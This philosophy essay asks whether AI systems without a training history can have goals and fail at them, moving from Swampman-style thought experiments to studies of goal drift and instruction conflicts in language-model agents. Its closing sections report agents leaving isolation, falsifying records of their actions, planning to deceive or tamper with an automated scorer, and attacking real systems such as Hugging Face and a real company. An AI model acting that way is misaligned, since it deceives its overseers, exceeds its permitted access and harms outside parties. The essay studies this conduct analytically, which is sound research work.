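Behavioural and mechanistic criteria let us identify what a system is heading for without looking at its past. Etiologists say that only a history of selection or learning can separate failing at a goal from doing something else. They can accept that a system without such a history is heading for something and still deny that it *fails* if it ends up somewhere else. A stream that dries up before it reaches the sea hasn't failed, because it was never supposed to get there. Opponents of this view reply that a system with no past can plainly want something and fail to get it.

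The route-planning robot can go wrong in three ways, and the arguments on each side are stronger for some of these than for others. It can miss its target, as it did when it fell into a pit that wasn't on its map. It can have a broken part, such as a jammed wheel. It can also have the wrong target, as it did when the user mistyped the coordinates and it drove faultlessly to the wrong cell.

### Swampman

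The usual test case comes from a 1987 paper by Donald Davidson, quoted in Sebastián's *Functions and mental representation* (2016). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, returns their greetings in English and moves into Davidson's house, and nobody can tell the difference.

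None of Swampman's organs exists because of what earlier organs did, so on the selected-effects theory his heart is not for pumping blood and his brain states are not for anything. Millikan accepts this result, and Butlin accepts the parallel result for agency. On this view, if Swampman hurries to a station and arrives after the train has left, he has not failed to catch it in the sense that Davidson would have.

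This verdict is easiest to accept for damaged organs. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, imagines having a heart attack just as an exact double appears, also clutching its chest. Lalor's heart is failing, because selection favoured hearts for pumping blood. But nothing is wrong with the double, because its heart isn't supposed to do anything. We think it should be pumping only because we compare it with a human heart. If we compared it with another species' heart, we might decide that the blocked artery was fine and the rest of the heart was faulty.

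Ryder, in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, makes a similar argument about beliefs. If Davidson were moved to a planet somewhat like Earth, we could say which of his judgements there were false, because his brain had formed its model of the world on Earth. Swampman's brain has the same structure, but we have no more reason to call it an accurate model of Earth than a very inaccurate model of somewhere bizarre. Ryder allows that we can assign "pragmatic" contents to Swampman's states, based on what they fit and how he is disposed to use them. But if one of those states fits elms and beeches equally well, nothing determines which it is about, whereas we could find out which trees had shaped the same state in Davidson.

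Sebastián's own example is a whole person who fails to get what he wants. A computer generates a random sequence of DNA, a machine synthesises it, and scientists put it into a cell with the proteins needed to read it. Almost every such cell would fail to develop, but the laws of nature allow one to grow into someone like us. Sebastián calls this person Randoman. Randoman goes into a shop to buy strawberries he thinks he has seen there, discovers that they are raspberries, and buys peaches instead.

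Sebastián argues that if we can fully explain what Randoman does without attributing representations to him, we don't need representations to explain our own behaviour either. If we can't, Randoman has representations that do not come from natural selection. This is a good argument against theories that require natural selection, but it is weaker against those that also allow learning, since Randoman has had years to learn about fruit. Swampman in his first minute is a harder case for those theories, because he has not had time to learn anything.

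### Can a thought experiment refute the theory?

Papineau argues that a goal without a history can't be failed. *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* calls the Swampman case "not even the start of an objection", and *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (Papineau 2022) explains why in more detail. Chemists discovered that water is H2O. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different composition would be fake water, so imagining one doesn't refute chemistry. Papineau thinks science has similarly shown that representation depends on selection, so Swampman would be a fake believer.

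Peter Schulte objects that the two cases differ, because being H2O explains how water behaves, whereas Swampman behaves exactly like Davidson without the history. Papineau replies that the essence of a kind has to explain why certain features occur together across its members, not how each member comes to have them. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses, swoop well and have large mouths or beaks, because similar selective pressures separately shaped them into hunters of flying insects. Animals that represent their surroundings also share several features, such as recognising the same thing under varied conditions and adjusting their responses by learning. Papineau argues that a common kind of selection explains why these features occur together.

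Even if this is right about representation, it doesn't settle whether Swampman can fail. Papineau concedes that theories without a historical requirement also distinguish true representations from false ones, and so have a standard for calling some of them incorrect. He thinks we need selection to explain the further idea that a mechanism was designed for something. Calling a part broken seems to imply that it was designed for something, but saying that someone missed a train may not.

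Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, uses Swampman differently, to find out what explanations in cognitive science rely on. Suppose we send Davidson to one laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling the scientists which is which. Both laboratories would explain their subject's memory and navigation equally well, in the same representational terms. Richmond concludes that these explanations do not rely on selection history, and that a theory of representation based on its role in science should not require such a history. Richmond accepts, though, that history is relevant to explaining how someone came to have a memory.

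### How soon could goals begin?

Lalor keeps a historical requirement but makes it very easy to meet. Suppose Lalor is waving away a fly when the double appears, also waving its hand. At that instant, the double's states are not about a fly. If there is a fly nearby, the double follows it with its eyes and keeps waving, and if there isn't, it stops. Lalor argues that feedback from the fly reinforces the states behind the movement and so gives them a causal reason to persist. The double then acquires goals and beliefs one at a time as it uses its abilities. Its desire to climb a beech tree, for instance, can come to be about beeches once the double starts getting information about where to find one.

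Shea's theory also lets a system that came about by chance acquire goals later, since it accepts learning as a source of functions. Lalor says that Millikan and Neander reject this possibility for Swampman because, without evolved perceptual abilities to build on, he can only "replica-learn" and acquire replicas of beliefs and desires.

Lalor's single act differs from learning. When a bird learns to eat red pellets, feedback changes its brain, and those changes explain what it does later. The fly keeps the double's hand moving, but the structures that control the hand would probably still have been there a minute later without the fly. Lalor's feedback therefore looks more like present guidance than a short history of selection, and if present guidance is enough, a history is no longer needed.

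### Functions based on the present

*Teleosemantics without Etiology* (Nanay 2014) drops the historical requirement. On its modal theory, a trait has the function of doing F if doing F would contribute to the organism's fitness. More exactly, there must be relatively close possible situations, other than the actual one, in which the trait does F and this helps, and they must be closer than any in which it does F and this doesn't help. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping because the animal would benefit if it pumped, and Swampman's heart has that function for the same reason. Ear wiggling doesn't have the function of killing predators, even though killing them would be useful, because the situations in which it would do so are too remote. Nanay says that how close a situation must be depends on what we are trying to explain.

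Nanay also accuses etiologists of circular reasoning. To say that my heart is for what earlier hearts did, we need to know which earlier things were hearts, and the most plausible way to identify them is by their function. As Sebastián explains it, Millikan answers that hearts belong to one kind because a process of copying connects them.

In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini defend another alternative, that a function is a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to an organism's present goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. If a mutation allows a bacterium to digest a new sugar, this ability has a function immediately. A lucky accident does not create a function, so if someone with a headache goes out for painkillers and escapes a bomb at the office, avoiding bombs does not become a function of headaches. A part malfunctions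 when it fails to make its contribution at the rate the situation requires. Slow digestion during a run is not a malfunction, because the muscles need the blood more.

Neither theory applies directly to language models or route planners, which don't reproduce and have no fitness. We could adapt the second theory by replacing survival with the system's own target, so that a wheel's function would be to help the robot reach G. But this assumes that G is already the robot's goal, which we would still have to establish from its behaviour or mechanism.

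### Hundertmark's dilemma

Hundertmark (2023) argues in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* that theories like Nanay's either make mental content too easy to lose or bring history back. These theories depend on dispositions, meaning what something would do under certain conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film wouldn't dissolve in water, but it is still soluble because it would dissolve under *standard* conditions, which don't include cling film.

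Suppose first that an ahistorical theory judges dispositions by a creature's actual body and surroundings. Timothy Schroeder's theory requires perceptual systems to be disposed to correct a representation that doesn't match the world. Someone wearing a blindfold can't make such corrections by sight, so their visual states would have no content. Yet people can hallucinate in total darkness, where they can't make such corrections by sight either. Nanay's theory concerns "pragmatic representations", the states that guide actions such as reaching for a cup. They have content only if carrying information would improve fitness. In a sheltered breeding programme, where nothing an animal does affects its reproduction, these states would have no content and the animal could not act at all.

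If the theory instead uses standard conditions, it needs to explain what makes them standard. For vision, they include light, healthy eyes and nerves in the right places. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible way to pick out this combination is that everything is working as designed, and that design in organisms depends on past selection. If so, a theory meant to be ahistorical would depend on history.

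The first part of the dilemma is less serious for targets than for perception. If we take off the robot's wheels, it can no longer reach G, but it still has G as its target because it stores G's coordinates and searches for a route there. The target is reasonably stable if it depends on the stored coordinates and the search rather than on the robot's chances of arriving. If we erase the coordinates, the robot does lose its target, but that seems the right result.

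To answer the second part, we need standard conditions that don't come from design. Hundertmark cites Sungho Choi's view that standard conditions depend on the disposition in question. Aluminium is superconductive because of what it does near −272°C, but water isn't fragile even though it would break if struck at that temperature. Nobody designed aluminium, so standard conditions don't always come from design. Hundertmark argues that vision needs a much more specific arrangement.

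A present-day standard can reveal some faults but may miss others. Suppose the wires to the robot's left and right motors are swapped, so that the program's "turn right" command makes it turn left. We could say that the wiring is faulty, or that the command really means "turn left". The first description fits the rest of the robot better, because its map and its record of its own position both rely on the command turning it right. We can discover this mismatch without knowing who built the robot. But if only one component is out of place and nothing else in the system depends on it, there may be no mismatch.

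Hundertmark considers it more promising to assign functions by type, so that a failing heart has the function that hearts in general perform. Dong and Piccinini's theory takes this approach. It helps with a heart in a population of similar hearts, but Swampman is the only one of his kind unless we group him with humans because he resembles them. Hundertmark doubts that appealing to types would avoid such problems.

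### Optimization without ancestors

Demski (2025), in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, takes a thing's meaning to be what it has been optimized to reflect. A training algorithm optimized a language model, people developed the algorithm, and evolution shaped people, but Demski sees no need for the theory to trace every purpose back to evolution.

Demski then distinguishes two senses of "optimized". Something is historically optimized if an optimizing process produced it. It is structurally optimized if we can predict its features well by supposing that it serves some purpose, whatever produced it. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimized from the start. They may also become historically optimized soon, because his brain improves them as he looks around and thinks about his situation.

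A drawback of the structural sense is that it counts chance patterns as meaningful. Gas particles somewhere in the universe have probably drifted for a moment into the pattern "1+1=2", and Demski accepts that the pattern means something in this sense. In the historical sense, neither the pattern nor Swampman's first thoughts mean anything. Demski treats the choice between the two senses as open.

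We can deny that the gas has a goal without appealing to history. A reply to Demski's post points out that nothing produces or uses the pattern in the gas, whereas Swampman has working systems that do both. The gas also wouldn't adjust if something disturbed it, while Swampman would look for another way to the station if he found the road closed.

### Two networks with the same weights

Imagine two language models with identical weights. Engineers trained the first on many tasks, including navigation. A random number generator produced the second model's weights, which match the first's by chance. The second model is essentially the Swamp LLM of Coelho Mollo and Millière, who deny that it has functions. Both models receive a grid and an instruction to go from A to G.

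| Position | Trained network | Chance-made network |
|---|---|---|
| Butlin's learning requirement | An agent, if its training included multi-step tasks | Not an agent |
| Millikan's derived functions, if training counts as selection | Supposed to reach G | Not supposed to do anything |
| Lalor's feedback | Has goals already | Begins to acquire goals when it gets feedback on its moves |
| Demski's historical sense | Optimized | Not optimized at first |
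| Demski's structural sense | Optimized | Optimized |
| Behavioural and mechanistic criteria | Has the goal if it passes the tests | Has the goal if the other network does |

No experiment on the networks could distinguish them. If they run on the same hardware and use the same random numbers to choose words, they produce the same text. Their activations match, and so do the effects of changing those activations. Further training on the same data would change them in the same way. Only outside evidence, such as the engineers' records, would show which was which.

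Knowing where a network came from can still help us predict what it will do. If we know only that one network was trained and the other was given random weights, we should expect the first to solve the maze and the second to produce nonsense. Once we know that their weights are identical, their origins make no further difference to our predictions. The positions in the table therefore agree about what the networks will do but disagree about how to describe them.

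A much smaller controller can arise by chance without a miracle. Suppose a robot moves along a track of ten numbered cells. At each step, its controller calculates

a × target + b × position

and moves right if the result is positive, moves left if it is negative, and stops if it is zero. A generator sets *a* and *b* independently to −1, 0 or 1. One of the nine possible pairs, *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, takes the robot to any target from any starting cell and stops it there. So a random draw produces a target-seeking controller one time in nine.

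If an engineer tries all nine pairs and keeps the one that works, an etiologist can say that selection gave the controller its function. If the generator produces the same pair on the first draw and nobody checks it, there has been no selection. Yet the two controllers now behave the same way for the same reasons. Suppose the target is cell 8 and an obstacle at cell 5 stops both robots at cell 4. It would be odd to say that only the first robot had missed its target, since both would turn round if we changed the target to cell 2.

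This example also raises some difficulty for Papineau, who says the comparison with water depends on creatures like Swampman being imaginary. If there were many of them, not all representers would share a history of selection. We can produce as many controllers by chance as we like. But they have few of the features Papineau finds in animal representation, so Papineau could deny that they represent anything. The example is more effective against the claim that nothing can *miss a target* without a history.

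### Which failures need a past?

A system can miss a target only if the target doesn't change to fit whatever happens. The planner's stored coordinates meet this condition. A prompted goal can also meet it if the model has formed a state that steers it towards G and keeps that state when its route fails. The network made by chance would then miss G in the same way as the trained one. An agent that decides to visit every corner fails if it misses one, even if visiting the corners served no other purpose.

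A broken part is harder to identify without history. A jammed wheel keeps the robot from G, but so does a wall, so being an obstacle isn't enough to make something broken. We can call the wheel broken because it used to turn, or because the robot's other wheels turn and its program relies on all of them. Now suppose a robot came together by chance with one wheel that has never turned, and its program steers successfully by dragging that side. Nothing about the robot's present condition favours calling this part a broken wheel rather than a working skid. If a factory had made the same robot, its design would settle the question.

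The same problem arises inside a network. If a storage fault changes one weight after training and the model begins to turn left at every junction, we can call the weight damaged because it differs from the value that training gave it. A network assembled by chance might have the same weight from the start. We could say that this weight prevents the network from reaching G, but not that the network used to work properly or that anything had shaped it to turn right.

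A target can be *wrong* only by some standard other than itself. The user can supply that standard. If a user asks for G and the model misreads the grid and heads for H, H is the wrong target by the user's standard, whether the network was trained or made by chance. Training can supply a different standard. The agent that was rewarded in training for reaching doors but learned to seek red things has the wrong target by the standard of its training. A duplicate made by chance would also seek red things, but it would have no training for that target to depart from.

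The robot whose targets come from a random number generator can therefore miss its target even though the generator couldn't have picked a wrong one. If the generator picks (1,2) and the robot gets stuck on the way, it has failed to reach (1,2), although any other cell would have suited the engineers just as well.

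## What happens when a given goal and trained tendencies conflict

After years of commuting, a driver heading to the shops on a day off may turn towards the office out of habit. The driver isn't trying to get to the office and wouldn't look for a detour if the road there were closed. When a language model departs from its instructions, it may likewise be following a habit from training rather than pursuing a goal. But training could also have given the model a goal that competes with the one in the prompt. In that case, we would expect the model to work around obstacles to the trained goal, which we wouldn't expect from habit alone.

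### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues first measured how GPT-OSS-20B behaves when nothing competes with the goal square. They ran it ten times on each of 300 random grids, allowing up to 1.5 times the number of moves in the shortest route. The share of moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest, and denser walls also lowered it. Reflecting a grid, rotating it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, which is evidence against the model relying on a habit such as always heading for one corner.

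In the next test, the grid had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in an identical grid without the key (71.4% against 75.5%).

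Each step in a grid takes the agent either closer to a given square or farther from it, so random wrong moves would go towards the key about half the time. The 75% figure is well above that, but it is based on few wrong moves, because fewer than 3 in 100 moves were wrong.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the prompt conflicted with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games, and that the model did not always suppress those associations. If so, both the prompt and the training influenced the model's moves within a single walk. They did not test this conjecture, and the key may instead have seemed relevant because the system prompt explains what keys and doors do. Researchers could compare the two explanations by giving the key a made-up name and keeping the description of what it does. If the model were no longer drawn to the key, that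 would favour the explanation based on training.

The accounts of goals describe a move towards the useless key in different ways.

| Account | What it says about the move | What the results show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict history | It has its own goal only if multi-step training rewarded collecting keys. An association picked up from reading about games is not enough. | Undecided, since nobody traced the tendency to a stage of training |
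| Derived functions | It is a misfire of a mechanism that is supposed to get the agent to the goal square. | Consistent, but any other wrong move would be too |
| In-context selection | The model repeats what worked earlier in its context. | Ruled out, since no key had helped earlier in the run |
| Behavioural criteria | Getting the key is a goal if it predicts what the model does. | Ruled out as the main goal, since the model left the key alone in 83% of runs. A weak preference remains possible. |
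| Mechanistic criteria | Getting the key is a goal if a state representing that outcome steers the move. | Untested |

One could apply the driver's detour here by putting a wall between the agent and the useless key. The agent would be pursuing the key if it went round the wall to get it, but would only have been distracted if it stepped towards the key, met the wall and carried on to the goal square.

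### The map inside the model

A model can also make a wrong move because it is mistaken about where things are. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to decode the contents of each cell from the model's activations, in grids without keys. In 11 × 11 grids, a non-linear probe identified 75.7% of cells and a linear probe 39.1%. The decoded maps were blurred, placing the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average but showing the walls poorly.

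The researchers then calculated the best moves on each decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% on average were right on the map. The model may have been moving sensibly towards a goal it had slightly misplaced, which would explain those mistakes without a rival goal or a trained habit. The estimate is uncertain because the probes also make errors. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded maps.

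The model writes out its reasoning before each move. The probes' maps of the grid were about 75% accurate before this reasoning and 60% after it. Another probe, which predicted the next ten moves at once, got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, against 25% for guessing. It was better at getting all five of the first moves right when it used activations from before the reasoning, but it still did so only 7.3% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid towards its next move.

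A mechanistic account depends on whether the represented goal steers the model's moves. The researchers copied activations into the original run from a run on a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its move. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so the result doesn't isolate a representation of the goal.

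### Drift in a trading simulation

A useless key diverts an agent for a few moves. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied slower changes they call goal drift, an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. Their agents managed the investments of a fictional firm, Apex Capital, over simulated quarters. The system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, gave the agent the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served one goal at the expense of the other.

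The researchers introduced the competing goal in two ways. In the first, the agent received news reports and emails that favoured the other goal, such as a complaint from a pension fund about poor returns, but never a direct instruction to switch goals. In the second, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit for a while as a step towards lower emissions, then return to its main goal once the fund reached a certain size. They also combined the two.

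They measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no competing goal:

GD = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_e is the share of the available money that the agent invested in line with its original goal, and φ_b is the same share in the comparison run. If the agent invests 80% of the money in line with that goal without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. A second score measures inaction, when the agent keeps stocks it should have sold.

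Every model drifted under pressure when the prompt simply stated the goal. When the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini had drift scores between 0.5 and 0.6 after 30 quarters, while the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9. When the goal was low emissions, all four scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A trained preference for protecting the environment could explain the difference, but so could more persuasive messages in favor of the environment, and Arike and colleagues do not determine which. Telling the agent that profit (or low emissions) was its only goal greatly reduced the drift.

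That emphatic wording did not prevent drift when the agents had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing profit for only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Haiku invested almost all its new money correctly but increasingly failed to sell its old stocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its main goal even after 64 quarters (more than 90,000 tokens) and showed only a little drift through inaction in the hardest condition.

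At the end of the runs that combined pressure with switching, the researchers asked each agent what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a goal that conflicted with the original one, while GPT-4o mini named one in a large majority of runs. The other two models fell between them, in the same order as their drift scores, so what these models said about their goals roughly matched what they did.

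### Copying and rewards in the context

Arike and colleagues changed the agents' context to find the cause of the drift. Replacing the profit phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token produced much less drift in almost every case, so the length of the context was not the main cause. They also replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings. Agents drifted more when their context contained more of these replies, which suggests that they were copying the pattern of their past replies. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

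If copying is the cause, in-context selection is not, because the gibberish had never earned the agent anything. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) describes a similar effect that Camassa and Shiller found that year, in which models that see repeated examples contradicting an instruction can begin to follow the examples. It adds that a model's scores on standard ability tests do not predict well how easily this happens. Selection may still have played some part in the main trading experiment, where agents that had begun to drift received articles praising their new strategy. To find out, researchers would have to vary only the praise.

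The gibberish is also a problem for behavioural criteria. An agent that only produces random strings can't use the trading tools, so it gets the maximum drift score even though no rival goal explains its behaviour. A high score therefore shows that the agent has stopped pursuing its original goal, but not that it has acquired another. When an agent instead steadily buys low-emission stocks and names low emissions as its goal, a behaviourist has good reason to say that its goal has changed. On the derived-function account, the agent is still supposed to maximise profits and is failing to do so. Both descriptions can be true, because the first is about what the agent is now pursuing and the second is about what its training and prompt together require of it.

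### Drift that a model inherits

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with models from 2025. With an emphatic prompt and a profit goal, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then gave the newer models a record of 30 quarters in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them continue from there. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently held to the goal.

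In this experiment, the context contained another model's history. The newer models had not bought the low-emission stocks themselves, so no earlier success of their own could have reinforced buying more. On a historical account of functions, they had acquired no new function from that record, just as a model that reads a forged record of button presses acquires none. The record still changed what some of them did, so predicting their behaviour depends on knowing the text in their context, whether or not the history it describes is theirs.

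The newer models also showed a wider gap than the older ones between naming a goal and pursuing it. When the goal switched from low emissions to profit, many models put new money into profitable stocks but kept their low-emission ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, because the prompt told the agents to use the whole budget, including their holdings. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini adhered to the goal consistently when the prompt spelled out this requirement and imperfectly when it didn't. Some apparent drift may therefore reflect a different interpretation of what the goal requires.

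Menon and colleagues tested models by having a user directly contradict the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B came next, although it had readily inherited drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user, yet it adapted immediately when the researchers rewrote the system prompt itself. So there may be several trained dispositions here, although the derived-function account might lead us to expect a single mechanism for following the system prompt that works well in some models and badly in others. An etiologist can still say what each disposition is supposed to do, but can't predict from that which one will prevail.

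Developers can change whether the given goal or the trained tendency prevails. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports results from adding pairs of conflicting goals, one in the system prompt and one from the user, to existing training on other conflicts. The addition raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-9B followed the prioritised instruction by 18.0 percentage points, and the rate for Gemma4-12B-it by 10.5. A model that keeps to the goal it was given is therefore also showing the effects of its training, and the conflict is between several trained tendencies, only some of which favour the prompt.

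### Habits that weaken with size

A simpler experiment uses instructions that conflict with something a model has learned to do very well. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told models to choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a review's sentiment, or give double the correct answer to a sum. They counted how often a model still gave the usual correct answer, using only questions it could answer correctly under normal instructions.

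On one set of reading questions, the Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion weights reverted to the usual answer 95.7% of the time, while the 27-billion-weight model did so only 4.2% of the time. The trend was similar elsewhere, except on one set of arithmetic problems, where the largest model reverted more often than the 9-billion-weight model.

The small models might have a goal of answering correctly, but habit is the simpler explanation. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the model's answer from its first token, so it had no chance to compare alternatives in writing. The result also shows a limit to what a model's training history can predict. These models have the same architecture and the same kind of later training, and differ mainly in size, yet one almost always ignores the unusual instruction and another almost always follows it.

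An agent can also fall short when nothing competes with its goal. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of distinct items, and a separate program checked the count. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed many of the tasks that required 50 items, but only three of nine in each condition when 100 were required. They often made sensible moves and then stopped too soon. Training may have favoured finishing promptly, but an early stop does not show that the agent's goal was to stop.

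### Privacy and security against the system prompt

The best evidence that trained values can override a prompted goal comes from coding. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a rule in the system prompt and 12 programming requests in a row. One rule required the agent to send out user records with personal details intact, and the opposite rule required it to anonymise them. Two other pairs of rules set security against convenience and against speed. In some runs, the code included comments with arguments for breaking the rule. The researchers ran each combination ten times with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

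GPT-5 mini never broke the rule to leave records intact when there were no comments, but it broke the rule almost every time when comments argued for privacy. Comments against privacy had almost no effect. When a rule favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini broke it more and more often, and in every run by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same asymmetry in the privacy test and in the test that set security against convenience. Grok Code Fast 1 showed the reverse in the privacy test, where it followed comments that argued for keeping the personal details.

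All three agents received comments from the same pool but responded in opposite directions, so the difference must come from something about the models, not from the comments alone. Saebo and colleagues suggest that Grok Code Fast 1 had weaker safety training. The comments may still not have been equally persuasive, since a notice that auditors have found a serious breach of privacy law is a better reason to change course than a remark that a model lost accuracy.

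A training history is most useful for prediction when a given goal conflicts with trained tendencies, because it indicates how an agent is likely to depart from the goal, though not when. GPT-5 mini, for example, followed the rule to leave records intact as long as no comments argued against it. Strong values also don't always override a given goal. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency room, while messages urged them to treat the most severe cases first. Most of the newer models followed the instruction to put insured patients first.

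Protecting privacy may be a goal of GPT-5 mini, or its training may merely disturb its pursuit of another goal. Saebo and colleagues had a second model check whether the agents had planned their violations. In the speed test, GPT-5 mini's explicit plans to break the rule rose from none to 100% by the ninth request. An agent that decides to restore a security check because the check will protect users is acting for a predicted outcome, and a behaviourist or a defender of hand-built planners' goals should accept that outcome as its goal. But in the convenience test, some agents broke the rule even without comments, and the second model found no plan to do so, so those violations look more like lapses. For mechanistic criteria, the written plans are only indirect evidence, because they may not reflect what produced the code.

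Applying the two historical accounts requires facts about training that can't be learned from the experiment. On Butlin's view, protecting privacy could be a goal if multi-step training had rewarded it. On the derived-function account, whether GPT-5 mini malfunctioned depends on what training selected for. It malfunctioned if training selected for doing whatever the system prompt asks, but if training selected for the response that human raters' norms favour, breaking the rule may have been what the model was supposed to do. In-context selection again fits the behaviour poorly, since the agents broke the rule more often as the comments accumulated but earned nothing by doing so.

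### Aims that nobody assigned

In these experiments, researchers supplied both sides of the conflict. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test formed aims of their own. Each agent had to retrieve secret data by exploiting a particular flaw in a program, but some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated began exchanging messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR studied those messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

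The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret data without exploiting the flaw. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would examine how they had obtained the data, so they tried to make their solutions look legitimate and hide signs that they had already seen the answer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that the most common reason the agents gave for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive or tamper with it. They only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

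The agents aimed to deceive a check that they expected but OpenAI had not set up, and they could have passed by submitting the data. No action could tend to achieve this aim, just as no action could tend to get the salmon to a stream that has dried up, so Wright's formula for goals fails here. A formula based on predicted outcomes succeeds, because the agents chose their actions according to what they thought the scorer would do.

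In-context selection can explain some of the agents' behavior, but not their aim of deceiving the scorer. Methods for falsifying the record of an agent's actions spread through the group after tests showed that they worked, and at least 7% of the transcripts contain signs of their use. On Garson's theory, these methods could have the function of altering the record, but not of deceiving the scorer, because no agent had yet managed to deceive it. That aim came from reading and reasoning, before any success could reinforce it.

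van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, hold that what an agent has itself learned and achieved always influences its goals. That is true of these agents, whose discoveries repeatedly changed what they worked on. But influence is a weaker relation than selection, and a hand-built robot that changes its route after finding a wall would satisfy it too.

One episode resembles unlocking a door to see whether an agent still wants the key. An agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the test. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. This suggests that the agent wanted access to Hugging Face only as a means to an end. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

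Helping the group is harder to explain by the assigned task. Some agents joined experiments that could ruin their own chances, to gather information for the others. A few had little to lose, since they thought seeing the answer had already disqualified them. But METR also describes a general inclination to help their "peers". If training had rewarded agents for cooperating, an etiologist could treat this as a goal with its own history. Greenblatt mentions that, according to OpenAI, agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so its findings don't show whether training selected for it.

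### Pursuing the assigned task too far

Anthropic reached a different conclusion about its own models in September 2026, after assessing four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Each model worked alone towards the secret data it had been told to find, and Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 set itself a series of intermediate aims. For example, it needed an email address to open an account on a public service, and a phone number to register the email address, so it looked for a way to pay for a phone number.

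These aims fit Butlin's account well, as fetching the key did. They also partly fit the derived-function account. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. The prompt specified the fictional company, so the attack was a misfire on the derived-function account. By behavioural criteria, the model was trying to get the secret data and had a false belief about where to look.

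Anthropic tested what influenced the models' behaviour by rerunning them from points in the transcripts with altered evidence. When it added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on its actions. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but this belief evidently influenced its actions less than its reasoning suggested. Analysis of its activations weakly supported this conclusion.

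The model's reading of the evidence was also biased. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The weights were the same, so the difference must have come from the context. The original model was many hours into a task that it could continue only if its surroundings were simulated.

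Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of this bias and found no single cause. Examples of biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training continued, so there is little sign that reward selected for them. Adding more training environments designed to improve the model's conduct reduced the bias. The model's prompt gave it the goal of looking for the secret data, and the bias made it easier to keep looking. Tracing the bias to a particular stage of training would not make misreading the evidence another of the model's goals.
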